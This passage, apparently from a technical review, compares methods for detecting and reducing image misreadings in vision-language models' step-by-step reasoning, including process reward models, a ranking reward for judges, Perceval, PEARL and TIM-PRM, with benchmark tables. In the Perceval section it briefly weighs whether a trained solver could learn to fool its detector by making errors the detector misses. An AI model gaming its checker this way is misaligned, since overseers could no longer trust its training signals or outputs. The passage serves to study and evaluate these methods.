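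On a test with equal numbers of true and false steps, macro-F1 can't be higher than accuracy, so the 7B model labelled at least 70.3% of the steps correctly. It would get about this score if, for example, it caught 61% of the false steps and wrongly flagged 20% of the true ones. At those rates, its flags would be less reliable on ordinary solutions, where most steps are correct. If 100 of 1,000 perception steps were misreadings, the detector would flag 61 misreadings and 180 correct steps, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

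The 33.3 also shows that learning to find logic errors doesn't teach a detector to find misreadings. Without perception labels, the models never saw an example of a wrong perception step, and both were worse at this task after training than before.

Perception labels also helped when the detector had to choose among several solutions. With the 7B detector choosing, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 50.0% to 54.0%, but only to 51.5% if the detector's training had left out perception errors. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025), the difference was smaller, with 63.5% accuracy when training included perception errors and 62.9% when it didn't. This comparison may exaggerate the value of perception labels, because 86% of the error labels were perception errors, so leaving them out removed most of the error examples.

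### Ranking a misreading below the correct response

Park and colleagues get closer to known facts by inserting the errors themselves. They started with responses that an existing dataset marked as the better of two, and kept only those whose answer a model such as GPT-5 (2025) judged to match the known correct answer.

The judge in training scores each correct response alongside its two altered versions, and its reward depends on the order in which it ranks them:

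| First | Second | Third | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Misreading | Misreading and bad reasoning | 1 |
| Correct | Misreading and bad reasoning | Misreading | 2/3 |
| Misreading | Correct | Misreading and bad reasoning | 2/3 |
| Misreading | Misreading and bad reasoning | Correct | 1/3 |
| Misreading and bad reasoning | Correct | Misreading | 1/3 |
| Misreading and bad reasoning | Misreading | Correct | 0 |

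A judge can miss the misreading and still earn quite a high reward. In the bar-chart example, a judge that preferred the solution with B at 60 to the correct one would still get 2/3, as long as it ranked the solution with 60 − 40 = 30 last. A judge that checked only the arithmetic and guessed between the other two solutions would average 5/6.

The training algorithm partly makes up for this. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards, so an attempt that gets the whole order right still stands out from attempts that earn 2/3.

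Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge-VL-7B (2025) in this way and repeated their earlier test, in which the judge has to prefer a correct response to one with only the perception altered:

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the correct response | 76.6% | 85.7% |
| Error, and wrong when asked directly | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| Error, but right when asked directly | 14.1% | 7.6% |

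Errors of the first kind fell by 29%, and errors of the second kind by 46%. If every correct preference came from a correct reading, the share of facts the judge read correctly rose from 91% to 93%, and the share of those readings it used rose from 84% to 92%. So it mostly got better at using what it could already read. That is plausible for Flex-Judge, whose developers had trained it to judge from text examples alone.

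The test uses the same kind of planted errors as training, so part of the gain may come from the detector recognising how an editing model writes.

A separate comparison with 10,000 training examples suggests a smaller benefit from planted errors. Before training, Flex-Judge's scores had a correlation of 0.404 with people's ratings. Training on ordinary pairs of better and worse responses raised this to 0.454, and training on pairs with planted errors raised it to 0.458. The ranking reward then raised it to 0.476. But people's ratings depend on much more than visual accuracy, so a judge could get much better at catching misreadings without its scores matching those ratings much more closely.

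### Penalising the misread words

Perceval, a detector from April 2026, compares each claim a response makes about an image with the image itself and quotes the false passages word for word. For the bar-chart solution, it should list only "B is 60", since the rise and the growth aren't claims about the image.

Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained 3B and 7B versions of their detector, Perceval, from Qwen2.5-VL (2025). Most of the training questions ask about small objects in large photographs, with a few on mathematics and general topics. Qwen2.5-VL models answered each question three times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) marked the errors. Because the errors come from the models' own answers, they are probably more realistic than planted ones, but the labels are only as accurate as Gemini's reading of the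 photographs. According to the paper's supplement, Perceval and Gemini use the same prompt, so Perceval learns to imitate Gemini's checks.

The paper's main text gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for Perceval. The evidence that it works is indirect and comes from the models that Min and colleagues trained using it.

In ordinary GRPO, the solver writes several responses to a question, and each one gets a reward for its final answer. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

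Advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two of four responses are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every word in a response gets the same advantage, and a positive advantage makes the word more likely in future. Perceval lowers the advantage of the words it flags:

New advantage = advantage − 0.1 × |advantage|

A flagged passage gets 0.9 instead of 1 in a response with the right answer, and −1.1 instead of −1 in a response with the wrong answer. Training therefore still reinforces a flagged misreading when the final answer is right, but 10% less than it would without the flag.

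With the penalty raised from 0.1 to 0.3, the 3B solver's accuracy on V\*, a test of finding small objects, was 78.5%, worse than the 80.1% it reached without any penalty. Min and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty also falls on harmless words inside the flagged passages. False alarms by Perceval could hurt accuracy in the same way.

With the penalty at 0.1, the trained solvers usually did better than with GRPO alone:

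| Benchmark | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* (small objects) | 80.1% | 83.3% | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| RealWorldQA (everyday photographs) | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 67.4% |
| BLINK (basic visual skills) | 49.1% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| MathVision (competition mathematics) | 23.4% | 26.3% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.3% | 86.5% | 85.2% | 84.4% |

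V\* has only 191 images, so the gains there amount to six questions for the smaller model and four for the larger. Most of the improvement came from GRPO itself, which had already raised the 3B model from 60.7% to 80.1%. The gain on charts is also uncertain, since another table in the paper gives 85.0% instead of 86.5%.

During training, the share of responses that Perceval flagged fell and then levelled off. Min and colleagues argue that it would have kept falling if the solver had learned to fool Perceval. But a solver that made new errors Perceval misses, while still making some it detects, would produce the same curve. Labels from an independent judge or from people would be a better test.

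Perceval can also help after training. When it flags a passage, the solver deletes everything from that point on and writes the rest again. With up to 16 rounds of this, the 3B solver reached 89.5% on V\*, compared with 85.9% for taking the most common of 16 answers.

### Questions about the facts a solution needs

PEARL, a training method from November 2025, tests the solver directly on the visual facts. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* that ordinary GRPO training clearly reduced a model's reasoning errors on a set of visual mathematics problems but left its perception errors almost unchanged. They therefore had GPT-4.1 (2025) write a perception checklist for each training question, with simple questions about the facts needed for the solution and short answers that a program can check. For the bar chart,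 these questions could cover the heights of A and B.

The solver answers the checklist five times, without reasoning first, and its average score decides what happens next. If the score is 0, the solver skips the main question. Otherwise it trains on the main question as usual, but with a weight:

Weight = the smaller of the checklist score and 0.5

The solver also earns a separate reward for its checklist answers.

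The gate can give the maximum weight even when the solver consistently misreads a fact. Suppose the solver reads A correctly and B as 60 in all five attempts. Its checklist score is 0.5, which is enough for the maximum weight. The checklist doesn't train the solver to read B either, because GRPO relies on differences in reward between attempts and these five have equal rewards. The checklist helps only if at least one attempt reads B correctly. The weight is also the same for every solution to a question, so it can't single out the solutions that contain the misreading.

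PEARL still improved results across six benchmarks of mathematics and logic, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 40.1% before training, 44.2% after GRPO and 47.9% after PEARL. Of the 3.7-point gain over GRPO, 1.6 points came from adding the checklist rewards, 1.2 from the gate and weighting, and 0.9 from other changes to the training algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues also tried longer checklists based on a detailed description of each image. These covered more of the picture but gave a lower average, 45.5%. For training a solver, it seems better to ask about the few facts the question depends on. This result may not carry over to detectors, which have to check whatever the solver claims, including "C is 35".

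PEARL doesn't produce a detector, because nothing in it checks the steps of a written solution. A solver could give B as 50 on the checklist and still write "B is 60" in its solution.

### Asking the image before judging the step

TIM-PRM, also from November 2025, asks its questions while checking a solution. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TIM-PRM*, first looked at why VisualPRM, the 2025 checker trained on labels from continuations, mislabels steps in VisualProcessBench. They sorted its mistakes by hand:

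| Type of mistake | Number |
|---|---|
| Missed a misreading | 20 |
| Gave a low score to a valid first step | 19 |
| Missed a false formula or other wrong knowledge | 8 |
| Gave a low score to a valid final step | 6 |
| Other | 4 |

The table adds up to 57, although the text gives a sample size of 50. Misreadings make up 35% of all the mistakes but 71% (20 of 28) of the errors that VisualPRM is known to have missed. These figures don't show what share of misreadings it misses overall. In Khanbayov and Kurban's test with planted errors, VisualPRM-8B had an average detection rate of 0.85, so the misreadings it misses may be mostly harder ones that occur naturally.

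Kuang and colleagues blame part of the problem on the judge's tendency to agree with a claim it has just read. When TIM-PRM reaches the step "B is 60", it plans what to check and can then generate an open question, such as "How tall is bar B?" Another model answers from the image without seeing the solution, and TIM-PRM then compares the answer with the step. LookBack instead checks whether B is at 60, which repeats the claim. Wang and colleagues' EVPV method also reads the image independently, but only once per problem.

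Qwen3-VL-30B (2025) wrote the example checks for training, and Kuang and colleagues kept about 13,000 solutions for which its verdicts matched the labels from continuations. Most solutions in the training data had no error, so the researchers gave those with an error up to ten times the weight. The weighting alone raised the smaller model's macro-F1 from 56.7 to 60.3.

The next table also shows how well each checker finds the first wrong step of a solution:

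| Checker (all 2025) | Macro-F1, all steps | F1, first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, untrained | 51.1 | 6.0 |
| TIM-PRM-2B | 60.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 61.1 | 17.2 |
| TIM-PRM-8B | 61.7 | 26.4 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 55.9 | 9.9 |

Training helped the 2B model a lot, but it added only 0.6 points to the 8B model's macro-F1. Its gain on first wrong steps is much larger, and that score matters more for misreadings because later steps often inherit an earlier misreading. These macro-F1 scores aren't directly comparable with Ong and colleagues' results on the same benchmark, because Kuang and colleagues count neutral steps as correct and Ong and colleagues leave them out.

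The 2B model's gain depends little on having a stronger model look at the image. Macro-F1 was 58.6 when Qwen3-VL-2B answered the questions, compared with 60.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 60.3 for Qwen3-VL-30B. Kuang and colleagues don't compare open questions with yes-or-no questions, so the benefit of asking independently still hasn't been measured. TIM-PRM-8B used the tool on 20.4% of wrong steps, about as often as on correct ones (21.6%), so it labelled most wrong steps without asking anything.

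### Image types absent from training

A detector is most useful on images that have no reference, and these may look quite different from the training images. Ong and colleagues' training set is large but very uneven. Their published percentages imply these numbers of labelled misreadings:

| Training images | Labelled misreadings |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | about 170,000 |
| Computer-generated scenes of simple objects | about 9,800 |
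| School science diagrams | about 5,300 |
| Infographics | about 3,100 |
| Charts | about 3,000 |
| Photographs | about 1,500 |

The puzzles in PerceptionProcessBench come from a different collection but are also abstract, so the score of 70.3 shows transfer to new puzzles but is little evidence of transfer to charts or photographs. Results on VisualProcessBench provide some evidence of wider transfer. The 3B detector's score there rose from 43.4 before training to 61.9, although the only mathematics in its training was elementary. It performed about as well as VisualPRM, which was trained on much more advanced problems. However, Ong and colleagues attribute the transfer to better detection of logical errors.

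About 45% of Park and colleagues' training set is general questions about photographs. Its only charts are maps, which make up 7%, and it has no web pages. After training, Flex-Judge's scores correlated slightly better with people's ratings on both charts (0.545, up from 0.513) and web pages (0.366, up from 0.321). But when it had to compare two responses, it agreed with people less often, dropping from 40.3% to 38.4% on charts and from 58.8% to 55.4% on web pages. Another judge with the same training, based on Qwen3-VL-4B (2025), improved slightly on both. Whether the training transfers may therefore depend on the starting model.

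For Perceval, the solver's results are more encouraging than the detector's. Min and colleagues applied the penalty only to perception questions, mostly about photographs, yet both solvers gained about three points on competition mathematics. Results on charts were mixed. BLINK tested the detector on less familiar tasks, including judging depth and matching points between pictures. Up to 16 rounds of checking and rewriting flagged passages raised the 3B solver's score only slightly, to 49.5%, compared with 48.8% for a single answer and 48.4% for taking the most common answer.

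Zhang and colleagues also tested PEARL on general images, including photographs and infographics, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average rose from 62.1% to 68.0%. They compared this result only with the untrained model, so ordinary GRPO might have produced part of the gain. A stricter test used only geometry problems for training. On MathVista, which also includes charts and other kinds of images, the 7B model scored 71.4% with PEARL and 69.5% with GRPO. The 3B model scored 60.2% with either method, down from 61.2% before training.

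TIM-PRM was trained on mathematical problems, and Kuang and colleagues leave everyday scenes and documents to future work. Their closest test of unfamiliar images is the MMMU part of the benchmark, which covers many university subjects. TIM-PRM-8B scored 13.4 there for finding the first wrong step, compared with 24.9 to 29.6 on the four mathematical parts. VisualPRM scored higher on MMMU, at 16.4, but far lower than TIM-PRM-8B on the other four parts.

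None of the five papers gives a separate detection rate for misreadings on a type of image left out of training. This would be fairly easy to test with charts. Researchers could train the detector without any charts, then use charts with data tables to measure how many misread values it catches and how many correct readings it flags.
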